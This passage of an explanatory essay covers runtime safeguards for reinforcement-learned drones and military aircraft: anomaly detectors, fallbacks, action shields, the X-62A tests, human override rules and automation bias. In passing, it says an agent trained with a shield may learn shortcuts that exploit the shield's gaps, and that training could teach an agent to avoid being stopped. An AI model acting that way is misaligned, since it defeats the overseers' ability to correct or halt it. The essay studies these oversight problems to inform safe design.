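Scores also varied widely between faults, which the averages don't show. The best detector for noisy sensors scored 0.999, but no detector scored above 0.636 when the fault altered only the effect of firing the main engine. Small changes were hard to detect too. Prediction error scored 0.927 when the fault made every movement 2.2 times as large, but only 0.608 when it made every movement 1.15 times as large.

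How well a detector appears to work also depends on how it is tested. Many detectors' anomaly scores rise late in a flight even when nothing is wrong, so comparing the moments after a fault with those before it makes the detectors look better than they are. One detector's result was 0.901 on that comparison, but 0.539 when Mittag and colleagues compared the same moments in faulty and normal flights.

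Detectors that need little computing can work well. The detector in *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses only the average of recent readings and the similarity of the latest reading to those before it. On standard tests with learned agents, it matched or beat more elaborate detectors. It was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average and needed roughly a six-hundredth of the computing, which suits a drone with a small processor.

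There is less evidence from drones. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) reports flights by a real drone in changed wind and clutter. Its detector ignores changes that do not affect the drone's performance. It needs a handful of trials to recognise one that does, so it suits an operator testing a new site better than a drone in the middle of a delivery.

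In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025) simulated over 5,000 flights around obstacles with PX4, a widely used autopilot that does not rely on reinforcement learning. They looked for erratic changes in the planned path. Depending on the dataset, 11% to 36% of unsafe states occurred without any significant sign of erratic behaviour, and only 50% to 74% of erratic decisions led to an unsafe state. Their detector recognised erratic behaviour with up to 96% precision, but its precision in predicting unsafe states was at most 74%.

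### Nine true alarms and fifty false ones

Suppose the delivery drone makes 1,000 flights and encounters something unfamiliar on 10 of them. The detector catches 90% of those flights and raises a false alarm on 5% of the rest.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 unfamiliar flights | 9 | 1 |
| 990 normal flights | about 50 | about 940 |

Only about 15% of the alarms are genuine. If the fallback is to return home, the drones will bring back more than five hearts needlessly for each one they bring back for a good reason. The dispatchers will soon expect every alarm to be false.

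Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more unfamiliar flights. Suppose it then catches 60% of the unfamiliar flights and raises false alarms on 1% of the normal ones, giving 6 true alarms and about 10 false ones. The company's records look better, since total alarms fall from 59 to 16 and the genuine share rises to 38%. But misses rise from 1 to 4, and these may not appear in the records unless someone is hurt. The change avoids about 40 false alarms but adds three misses, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 13 times as bad as a needless fallback.

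Researchers also feel pressure to make alarms less sensitive. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) used alarm rates to predict how well robots would perform in altered conditions. For one policy, the conformal threshold flagged most of the observations from those conditions, so the researchers made it less sensitive, allowing alarms on 20% of normal observations instead of 35%. This was excusable because they had only 70 normal observations for calibration and were not guarding a robot in use. A company might make the same change with less justification, to reduce late deliveries.

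A false-alarm rate that is low per minute can be high over a whole delivery. Lee's threshold allows about 0.05 false alarms per minute of flight, so a ten-minute delivery has a 39% chance of at least one if false alarms occur independently. A false alarm only makes Lee's drone brake to a hover, which is much less disruptive than abandoning the delivery.

A second check can remove many false alarms without raising the first threshold. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a fast detector that compares a description of the scene with descriptions from earlier flights. When the detector finds something unusual, a language model decides whether the drone needs to intervene. In written scenarios for an air taxi, GPT-4 recognised 89% of the dangerous anomalies and wrongly intervened on 10% of the harmless ones.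 At those rates, the delivery drone's 59 alarms would fall to about 8 true ones and 5 false ones. Today's models are far stronger, so they would probably do better.

### The playground becomes a field hospital

Suppose a flood hits the town and medics turn the playground into a field hospital. The delivery drone flies past at its usual height and speed, in ordinary wind. If the camera's training images included summer fairs, then tents, vans and people on the grass are also familiar, so all the unfamiliarity scores could stay low.

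The guideline now requires something different, because patients are there day and night and a night flight over the site is no longer harmless. Rescue helicopters may need the airspace, and the hospital may even be where the heart should go. The change is even greater for a military drone, because the law of war gives medical units special protection, and the only visible sign of that protection might be a red cross a few pixels wide.

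A more sensitive detector would not solve this, because the scene resembles the training data even though the use of the place has changed. The most reliable remedy is probably for the town to phone the operator, who can then close the area on the drone's map.

A detector can also flag harmless situations as unfamiliar. In *Crazyflow* (2026), a drone trained by reinforcement learning without varied simulation stayed stable with a low battery, a missing propeller guard or about 25% more mass. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy that kept its success rate when the experimenters raised the drone's weight and thrust together, far from the training conditions. A detector that checked weight could have grounded the heavier drones unnecessarily.

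The 2021 detector ignores changes that do not affect performance, which would prevent some of these false alarms. But the delivery drone's performance is measured in points, and it earns the same points for flying over a field hospital as over an empty field, so the detector would ignore the hospital too.

Vision-language models, which can interpret images, are more promising because they can recognise what a place is for, but they still tend to mistake unusual things for dangerous ones. *Hazard or Anomaly?* (Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of 610 images, each labelled separately for whether it is anomalous and whether it is hazardous. When Google's Gemini 3 Flash reasoned step by step, it found 96% of the hazardous images, but 27% of the images it called hazardous were not. On another set of images, a common source of error was misreading context, such as mistaking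 ketchup on a person for blood.

The best combination of model and prompt still got 23% of the labels wrong. Newer models may do better, but Indukuri and colleagues also made the test easier than real life by leaving out images that the people labelling them could not agree on.

### Hover, return, land or abort

A fallback is usually a fixed sequence. *Fly0* (2026) describes one for a real drone that relies on a remote service to interpret instructions and locate its target. The drone hovers if its latest guidance is more than four seconds old. If the service is unavailable for more than ten seconds, the drone returns home or makes an assisted landing. These rules depend on how old the guidance is, regardless of what is underneath the drone.

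The table shows how four fallbacks would work in three invented cases. In the rescue, the drone is keeping a camera on a swimmer at sea so that a lifeboat can find them, and smoke has triggered the alarm. "Abort" means giving up the task, but doesn't specify what the drone does next.

| Fallback | Low battery over a crowd | Jammed satellite navigation | Rescue in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hover | The battery runs out above the crowd | The drone may drift in the wind | The swimmer stays in view, but the drone may obstruct a helicopter |
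| Return | The drone leaves the crowd but may fall on someone else | The drone may not be able to find its way | The lifeboat loses the swimmer |
| Land | The drone comes down on people | The drone may come down on a road or a playground | The drone lands in the sea |
| Abort | The drone saves power but still has to come down | The drone still does not know where it is | The lifeboat loses the swimmer |

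Hovering is the best choice for the swimmer but close to the worst for the crowd. Landing straight away might be right for a jammed drone over an empty field, but not over a motorway. A drone could try to choose by looking at what is below, but if strange pictures from its camera set off the alarm, it would be relying on the same pictures to pick a landing place. It could also ask a person to decide, if someone can answer in time.

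In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) point out that even a sensible instruction such as "land in a parking lot" could send a drone into people or a burning building. In their system, engineers describe suitable landing places in words, such as "empty flat roofs". During normal flight, a vision-language model finds such places in the camera image, and the drone stores their positions. Another model lists possible dangers, such as high temperatures or nearby people. In an emergency, the drone checks its surroundings against that list and plans a path to a stored site.

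Preparing in advance saves time in an emergency. On a real quadrotor, finding landing places beforehand took 5.8 seconds and listing dangers took 4 to 16 seconds, depending on the model. During an emergency, the safety check took about a hundredth of a second and planning the path took 1.3 seconds. A drone flying at 10 metres a second would cover 13 metres before it had a path. The vision-language model sometimes proposed sites near people or cars, so the safety check is essential. The system keeps a fixed distance from each danger and does not allow for moving obstacles or wind.

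Ganai and colleagues tracked the quadrotor with motion-capture sensors, so their experiment did not test what happens when a drone loses track of its position. *Attack-Aware Intrusion Risk Monitoring for Aerial Surveillance via Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) comes closer, describing a small drone that flew near no-fly zones while a monitor estimated the risk of entering them, even when some position readings were false. An overhead system also tracked that drone, and the experimenters falsified only one channel of readings. A delivery drone over a town would need another trustworthy source of position readings, such as a camera that recognises landmarks.

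A drone can also lose its options while it waits for a decision. Sinha and colleagues' planner slows the drone as soon as the fast detector raises an alarm, and keeps it within reach of every available landing place until the language model answers. In 500 simulated scenarios, with up to 1.5 seconds for an answer, the drone always reached the place the model chose. A planner that started looking for a route only after the danger was confirmed succeeded in 15%, and one that planned ahead but ignored the delay succeeded in 23%. When the real quadrotor's computer queried GPT-4 over the internet, an answer took 19 seconds on average, so allowing only 1.5 seconds would not have been enough.

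### Better than an untrusted policy

Engineers can argue that a fallback only has to do less harm than a policy that nobody trusts in that situation, even if the fallback isn't safe everywhere. This is a fair standard, because demanding a perfect fallback would leave the drone following the policy when it is least reliable.

The comparison also has to include the false alarms, though. Suppose the policy harms someone on 20% of flights with true alarms and 0.1% of flights with false ones, while the fallback harms someone on 1% of flights in both cases. Over the 59 alarms, someone would be harmed on about 1.85 flights under the policy and about 0.6 under the fallback. The fallback is clearly better, even though it makes the 50 normal flights ten times as dangerous. But if the fallback harmed someone on more than about 3% of flights, as it might in a crowded city, switching it off would be safer.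 Counting the harm from hearts delivered late would lower that limit further.

A fallback can do worse than its designers expect. The first version of Lee's safety layer includes emergency manoeuvres. In a pilot, this layer was flying the drone in 10 of the 11 crashes, and eight of those 10 were into obstacles beside or behind the forward-facing camera. Lee's later version keeps a 15-second memory of obstacles that have left the camera's view.

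A fallback helps only if the detector raises an alarm. The detector may not raise one over the field hospital, and the drone will then keep following its policy.

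## Blocking unsafe actions in flight

A shield checks every action the policy proposes, in familiar and unfamiliar conditions alike, and replaces any that would break a limit, without waiting for an alarm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), an early paper on the method, points out that a shield needs no knowledge of the agent's inner workings because it judges only the actions the agent proposes. But engineers must supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when.

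The learned policy therefore optimizes the flight, and a much simpler program, which people can verify, can override it. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), reinforcement learning is explicitly meant to improve performance, not to guarantee safety. The safety check predicts a single safety-critical quantity one step ahead, and a conventional controller takes over if the prediction passes a threshold. The designers set the threshold low enough that this controller still has its full power to recover.

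### One decision of a shield

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that repeats the same steps at every decision. Suppose the delivery drone is 3 metres from the playground's outline, flies towards it at 4 metres a second and makes two decisions a second. The shield first checks whether the drone could reach the outline before the next decision. If it couldn't, no action would break the rule and the policy could choose freely. Here it could, so the policy supplies several candidate actions, and the shield predicts where each would leave the drone.

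The shield then subtracts a margin for error:

score = predicted distance − 2Γ

Γ is an error size that recent predictions have rarely exceeded. The shield updates Γ in flight with a form of conformal prediction, which also sets thresholds for detectors.

| Candidate action | Predicted distance | Score in steady wind (Γ = 0.6 m) | Score in gusts (Γ = 1 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry straight on | 1.0 m | −0.2 | −1.0 |
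| Bear left | 1.4 m | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Brake | 1.6 m | 0.4 | −0.4 |

In steady wind, the shield blocks the first action and picks at random from the safest of the rest. In gusts, no candidate action has a positive score, so the shield takes the least bad one and brakes. Like the insulin shield in the diabetes study, it depends on the policy to suggest at least one good action.

### How fast the drone may close in

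A short look ahead is not enough for a fast drone. At 15 metres a second, a drone that can slow by 5 metres a second every second needs 22.5 metres to stop. A control barrier function restricts the drone well before it reaches the outline. Engineers define a margin h, such as the distance to the outline, which is positive while the drone is safe and zero at the limit. The shield then allows only commands that satisfy

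ḣ + α(h) ≥ 0

where ḣ is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a function that is zero when h is zero and grows with h. In words, the margin may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly the less of it is left. If α(h) is 0.5h, a drone 20 metres from the outline may approach at up to 10 metres a second. At 10 metres it may approach at 5, and at 2 metres at only 1. When the policy's command would break the condition, the shield substitutes the closest command that satisfies it.

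This works only if the drone can slow down as fast as the rule requires. At 30 metres the rule allows it to approach at 15 metres a second, but to keep within the rule from there, it would have to decelerate at 7.5 metres per second squared, which is faster than it can brake. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) say the method's main difficulty is constructing a function that a vehicle with limited power can always satisfy.

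### A trusted manoeuvre in reserve

Engineers can instead choose a backup manoeuvre they already trust, such as braking to a hover, and keep the drone out of any position where that manoeuvre would come too late. In model predictive shielding, one of three methods that Kim and colleagues compare, the shield simulates one step of the policy followed by the backup manoeuvre. If the simulated drone stays clear of the outline throughout and ends in a safe hover, the shield allows the policy's action. If not, the real drone starts the backup manoeuvre immediately, which is still safe because the previous check passed. As long as the simulation is accurate and the first position was safe, the drone can always reach a safe hover.

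The shield can brake unnecessarily because it checks the safety of the backup manoeuvre instead of what the policy would have done. For example, a drone might be flying at 15 metres a second down a street that ends at the playground, and the policy is about to turn into a side street. The shield checks every tenth of a second, or every 1.5 metres. At 25 metres from the playground's outline, the drone passes the check, because one more step would leave it 23.5 metres and it needs 22.5 to stop. It fails the next check and brakes, although the turn would have been safe.

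Gatekeeper, another of the methods, simulates the policy for longer before switching to the backup. Its simulation would show that the drone can complete the turn and then brake in the side street, so it would not intervene. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the policy act wherever model predictive shielding does, and it may do so elsewhere too. Its benefit depends on how far ahead it simulates.

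### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues applied the same arrangement to the use of force. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes their ethical governor as a separate module for an autonomous weapon's targeting system. When the system proposes an attack, the governor checks it against prohibitions and obligations from the law of war and the rules of engagement. If the attack breaks a prohibition or leaves an obligation unmet, the governor vetoes it. Otherwise it estimates the collateral damage and can alter the attack, searching for the weapon, targeting pattern and release position most likely to neutralise the target with the least harm to others.

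If a recogniser labels a farmer as a fighter, the governor can apply its rules correctly and still allow an attack on him. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises the question of how anyone could ensure that people are classified correctly in wars where soldiers may not wear uniforms and even humans struggle to tell them from civilians.

*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) points out that safety checks also miss harm that builds up over many actions, because they judge only single actions or short plans. Later designs that simulate an action's consequences before approving it have the same gap. Fifty attacks that each fall just within the limit on civilian harm would all pass, however large the total. The paper proposes keeping a running total of deviations that people can audit during the mission.

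### Learned agents behind 200 limits

The strongest flight evidence comes from the X-62A, the modified F-16 later used in the missile-evasion tests. In September 2023 it flew mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. Its agents used reinforcement learning. They learned from rewards in "billions" of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

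The Air Current reports that the system protecting the X-62A monitors over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. The system dates from the late 1990s, and the test team left it unchanged when they installed the learned agents. The chief test pilot, Bill Gray, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but said that each test carried no more risk than normal F-16 flying.

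Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, and that the safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights. Kohler does not say how often the automatic limits cut in, so the lack of pilot intervention alone does not show how well the agents would have behaved without those limits. The independent check also sped up the work. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that engineers could revise an agent using flight data and fly it again within hours.

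The test school's commandant, James Valpiani, said there were "no violations of the training rules", which he described as codifying airmen's safety and ethical norms. The Debrief's *DARPA’s Groundbreaking “ACE” Program and X-62A Becomes First AI-Controlled Jet to Dogfight* lists avoiding collisions in the air and with the ground, and following combat rules. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024) mentions combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and limits that stop a pilot from breaking the jet. It adds that earlier agents, which won all five simulated fights against human pilots, had not yet learned to follow such rules.

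These physical and procedural limits govern how hard the aircraft may turn, how close it may come and where it may use a weapon. The flights are good evidence that a learned agent can fight within measurable limits. They did not test whether it can follow the rule of distinction, because the opponent was a known aircraft in an arranged exercise and the agents did not have to judge whether a target was lawful or whether civilians were nearby.

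In April 2026, an AI agent on the X-62A completed 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet using live infrared data. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) also describes a parallel programme, Have Holidays. In that programme, engineers installed a third party's agent and evaluated safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within operators' limits. Ryan reports no results for the rules.

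AI agents have since flown F-16s closer to the standard model. The US Air Force modified a group of them under a programme called VENOM and began check flights in June 2026. About a month later, according to *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026), an agent was controlling one in the air while a pilot on board monitored it. The pilot can change between human and AI control with a switch. DARPA (2026) does not say how the agents learned. Their programme is called Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, but that does not mean they were trained with reinforcement learning. Valpiani, by then a DARPA programme manager, acknowledged that "many hard questions remain" about how far people can trust combat AI in real war.

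### Pilots try to break the barrier

Engineers tested a shield based on control barrier functions on the X-62A in September 2024. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system that blends two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ = e^(−β × max(0, h))

Here h is the smallest margin the aircraft would have if it began its backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, at that moment. When h is large, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has control. As h falls to zero, λ rises to 1 and the backup takes over. The constant β determines how late this happens. If β is 0.1 and h is in metres, the backup has about 5% of the control at 30 metres and 37% at 10.

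A human pilot flew all 14 tests and deliberately tried to break the limits, so the tests were demanding, but they do not show how the system handles a learned agent. The system held the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet in one test and repeatedly kept it out of forbidden airspace in others. It was also set to limit the load on the aircraft to 4 g, four times the force of gravity, but the measured load briefly exceeded this by fractions of a g. The model oversimplified how the controls respond and left out wind, which matters far more to a small delivery drone than to a fighter.

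Singletary and colleagues found the system overcautious near the altitude floor, where it intervened relatively far from the limit. When the pilot kept pushing towards an altitude limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the system. A learned policy could conflict with a shield in a similar way. If the delivery drone's policy keeps proposing the direct route and the shield keeps stopping it at the outline, the drone may hover there until its battery runs low.

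### When the shield approves the wrong route

In the delivery example, suppose the shield blocks any route with a predicted risk above 15% of straying over the playground. Its model comes from the old town, where the direct route carries a 10% risk. In the windier town the real risk is 30%, but the shield still predicts 10% and approves every direct flight. The drone therefore strays as often as it would without a shield, and the operator could easily mistake the lack of interventions in the log for good behaviour.

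Lowering the threshold to 5% would stop these flights, but it would also stop every direct flight on calm days, when the mixture of routes already meets the operator's average limit. The engineers would be using a stricter threshold to make up for a model that is wrong about the wind.

If the engineers correct the model and a street market then draws a crowd under the detour, the shield forbids both routes, because the direct one is too risky and the detour is certain to pass over people. A drone still at the depot can wait if the patient can wait. A drone already in the air has to do something, and choosing the least bad action requires a common scale. If that scale is the expected number of people under the drone, a 30% chance of passing over 20 children counts as 6 and a market crowd of 200 counts as 200, so the drone flies direct. If any risk to children outranks any risk to adults, it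 takes the detour. As with written rules that conflict, the engineers have to decide on the ranking beforehand.

A shield also protects only what its model represents. If a playground is turned into a field hospital, a shield that checks only position and time of day will keep approving night flights over the patients. And if the policy and the shield use the same satellite receiver, a 20-metre position error affects both, so the shield is not a fully independent check.

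### Shields that adjust to hidden changes

The shield by Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues is meant for conditions that the robot cannot observe directly, such as friction or its own mass. It predicts movement with a weighted sum of functions learned beforehand, and recalculates the weights from the robot's recent movements. The policy also receives the weights, so both the shield and the policy adjust without retraining. In the windy town, such a shield could raise its risk estimate after a few gusts, if the drone meets them before it reaches the playground.

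Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues prove a limit on the long-run share of steps that break the rule:

share of steps ≤ δ + ε(1 − δ)

δ is the probability that a prediction error exceeds Γ, and they aim for 2%. The other term, ε, covers the failure to find a safe action. If a safe action is always available, the limit is 2%. If ε is 0.1, it rises to 11.8%. Even 2% is loose for a controller that acts fifty times a second, because it permits an average of one violating step every second. The real rate may be much lower, but the theorem doesn't promise that.

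The proof also assumes that the prediction errors stay within Γ as often as intended, and that the safety measure changes smoothly from one step to the next. A sudden gust round the corner of a building could make the predictions inaccurate before the shield has any data on it. The shield usually looks only one or two steps ahead, so it may detect too late that a fast drone needs to brake.

The experiments used simple simulated robots trained with physical settings such as gravity, mass and friction between 0.3 and 1.7. The robots were then tested with more obstacles and with settings from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5. Combining the shield with a change to training that discourages risky actions kept violations low and still earned good rewards on all the tasks, even though the rival methods received the true values of the hidden settings. Constrained policy optimisation also kept violations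 low but earned less reward. The combination increased running time by 5% to 45%.

All the robots were simulated. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues warn of "false confidence" if people trust the guarantee outside its assumptions, and recommend using a shield as one layer among several. They also suggest reporting how often the shield steps in, because a change in that rate can help reveal that the robot has left familiar conditions. This would not detect the wrong model in the windy town, because the shield never steps in there.

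### An agent that is no better behaved

Critics can object that a shield doesn't change the agent's policy. The delivery drone's policy still favours the direct route, so the full risk returns whenever the shield is wrong or stops working. Training the agent with the shield running may make this worse, because the agent can learn unsafe shortcuts that the shield fails to block. Adding the shield only after training avoids teaching the agent to exploit gaps in the shield, but each intervention may then push the drone into states it never encountered in training.

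The usual argument for a separate check is that people can verify it. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) applies formal proof to a robot's ethical decisions. Such proof is far more practical for a short list of rules than for a large neural network. Engineers also have to verify the check only once, however often they retrain the policy. On the X-62A, the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 flights, while the system that monitored the limits stayed the same.

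This reply is convincing for altitude, load and position, where engineers can measure the limit and test the check against it. It is much weaker for a guideline that depends on who is below or why they are there.

Better training is useful even with a good shield. If the shield misses one unsafe proposal in twenty, an agent that makes such a proposal on 10% of its flights will carry out an unsafe action on about 50 flights in 10,000, while one that does so on 1% will carry one out on about 5. In tests by Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, the shield and the safer training each reduced violations, but using both gave the best balance of safety and reward.

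## Giving a person the power to stop the drone

Human override is a person's power to veto, stop or replace the drone's action. A shield would approve a night flight over the field hospital, but a dispatcher watching the camera picture might recognise the tents and call the drone back. Guidelines for armed drones often rely on human override, but they differ on how closely the person must be involved.

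### Approval, veto and limits set before launch

A person can approve each important action before the drone takes it, which engineers call being "in the loop". They can instead supervise the drone and veto actions that look wrong ("on the loop"), or only set limits before launch and let the drone act freely within them ("out of the loop").

Nobody can approve every command from a learned flight controller that acts fifty times a second, so people approve larger steps, such as choosing a route, landing or attacking.

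| Form of control | Rule for the delivery drone | If the dispatcher does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | It flies direct only if the dispatcher agrees | It takes the detour |
| Supervision with a veto | It flies direct unless the dispatcher forbids it | It flies direct |
| Limits before launch | It may fly direct only at night | It flies direct at night and takes the detour by day |

When a dispatcher doesn't respond to a request, a drone that needs approval takes a detour, while one that the dispatcher can only veto flies its planned direct route. Suppose 10 of 1,000 planned direct flights would pass over a crowd, and the dispatcher misses one request in five but judges the rest correctly. Requiring approval keeps every flight away from the crowd but sends 198 harmless flights on unnecessary detours. With only a veto, no harmless flight is delayed, but two flights pass over the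 crowd.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, classifies American weapons similarly. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets by itself. The directive calls an autonomous weapon "operator-supervised" if its operator can step in before the damage becomes unacceptable. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop, and operator-supervised ones with a human on the loop.

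Under the directive, an operator can select a group of targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class such as "tanks". Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on what the operator does, regardless of the weapon's software. A missile with hand-written rules can therefore be autonomous, and a drone trained by reinforcement learning can be semi-autonomous.

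### How much control is enough

Campaigners and diplomats often call for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 brought into treaty talks in 2013. States have not agreed on a definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two conditions for such control. The system must respond to the moral reasons of the people responsible for it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands its abilities and accepts responsibility for its effects.

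The delivery drone fails the first condition over the field hospital because its flight does not change even though there is now a strong reason to stay away. Giving the dispatcher a stop button would not help unless the dispatcher also knew about the hospital. A drone with no button could still meet both conditions if it reliably responded to the right facts and someone understood it well enough to answer for it, but it is much harder to know whether a drone responds reliably than to check that it has a button.

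The American standard is looser. Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes an earlier government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level can vary between weapons, settings and even functions of one weapon. People must judge how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they need not control it manually. The directive does not require a human in the loop (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so a person may assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

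The 2023 text does require a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and an area that match its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Its controls must show the operator what state it is in and how to deactivate it. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive this review in urgent cases. None of this covers the delivery drone, because the directive excludes unarmed platforms.

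It is unclear whether the 2023 wording still stands. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update the directive. It called for AI systems that respect the chain of command, but did not repeat the phrase about human judgement. It also sought to stop companies from being able to disable AI systems that American forces depend on, so a manufacturer could not keep its own stop button. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid update, including the risk that it would reduce the ability of commanders and operators to use their judgement.

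The 90 days ended on 3 September, and it is uncertain whether the department has issued a new version. Congress must receive notice of any change within 30 days. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee included the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in its draft of the annual defence bill. If that draft became law, the department could no longer drop the requirement by rewriting its own directive.

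### What an override needs

Someone who wants to stop a drone in flight needs:

- a working link, to receive the drone's data and send a command back
- enough time for the command to make a difference
- an accurate picture of what the drone is doing and what is around it
- attention, at the moment when something goes wrong
- the willingness to disagree with the machine, and with anyone who is waiting for the delivery.

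Training must also not have taught the agent to avoid being stopped. Even without that problem, if each item on the list is present 90% of the time and they fail independently, all five are present only 59% of the time. In practice they often fail together, because an emergency that leaves little time usually makes the situation more confusing too.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a decision that failed because it was based on a mistaken understanding of the situation. In August 2009, Ramos was leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers.

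Ramos still argues that humans should make lethal decisions in close ground combat, where a figure at a window may be hanging out washing or preparing to shoot. The same story could support the opposite conclusion, since the human had several sources of information and made the wrong decision. Ramos answers that AI might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions, with a person still making the decision. That division of work seems sensible, but it depends on the person giving the machine's advice the right weight.

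### A ten-second budget

Suppose the delivery drone is flying towards the playground at 20 metres a second, and an alert sounds when it is 200 metres away. The dispatcher has ten seconds to act before it arrives. The times below are illustrative.

| Step | Time used | Distance left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Delay on the link, in both directions | 1 second | 180 m |
| Understanding the alert | 6 seconds | 60 m |
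| Deciding what to do | 2 seconds | 20 m |
| Remaining | 1 second | 0 m |

The drone cannot stop in the last second. If it can slow by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 40 metres to stop from this speed, but it has only 20. It therefore stops 20 metres inside the playground, even though the dispatcher did everything right.

To stop at the edge, the drone would have to raise the alert at 220 metres. An earlier alert gives the dispatcher more time, but it will probably produce more false alarms. Flying more slowly may be better. At 15 metres a second, the drone covers 135 metres while the dispatcher responds and another 22.5 while it brakes, so it stops more than 40 metres short of the playground.

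The budget assumes the dispatcher is already watching this drone. A dispatcher who watches five drones in turn, for four seconds each, looks away from each one for 16 seconds at a time. In 16 seconds, a drone flying at 20 metres a second travels 320 metres, so it could pass the 200-metre mark and reach the playground unseen. A loud alarm would draw the dispatcher's attention sooner, as long as only one drone needed help.

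But new conditions tend to affect several drones at once. If a squall sets off all five alarms together and the dispatcher needs eight seconds to understand and decide on each, they don't start on the fifth until 32 seconds have passed. So one person may be able to supervise the drones comfortably on an ordinary day but not in the kind of weather that makes supervision necessary.

Robotics researchers estimate how many machines one person can run with a simple formula:

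number of drones = (time a drone can go unattended ÷ time it needs when attended) + 1

If each drone can fly unattended for 16 seconds and then needs 4 seconds of attention, the formula gives a capacity of five drones per operator. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) point out in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that this ignores the time drones spend waiting while the operator deals with others, works out what a drone is doing, or fails to notice that it needs help. In their simulation, counting these waits cut the estimated capacity by up to 67%, mostly because operators lost track of the situation. The cut was still 36% with a highly automated system where operators stepped in only for exceptions. Those cuts would reduce the five drones here to one or two in the worst case and about three with the highly automated system.

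An experiment by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared approval with veto more directly. Twelve people each ran one, two and four simulated drones while looking for targets. They either controlled the drones by hand, approved the computer's proposals, or let the computer proceed unless they objected. For half of them, the computer's advice was wrong 5% of the time. People performed clearly better with approval than with either alternative. The study had only twelve people and at most four drones, so it can't show that approval would still work best for someone running twenty drones.

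### Why people let the machine decide

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no warning, instead of looking for evidence oneself. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that reported problems, and they knew that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments were completely reliable. When the aid did not report a problem, these students noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid gave advice that the instruments contradicted, the students using it followed the advice about 65% of the time.

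Professionals make similar mistakes. Mosier and colleagues (1998) tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator that gave a false warning of an engine fire while other instruments read normal. All the pilots who got the false warning shut the engine down, and about two-thirds of them later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had not been there. An operator who makes this kind of mistake might therefore give an accident investigator a sincere but wrong explanation for agreeing with the machine.

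People can be worse at catching a machine's failures when it is usually reliable. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked people to supervise an automatic engine monitor while they did other tasks. They caught about a third of the monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four in five when its reliability varied. After a delivery drone has behaved perfectly for a year, its dispatcher may be poorly prepared for its first serious mistake.

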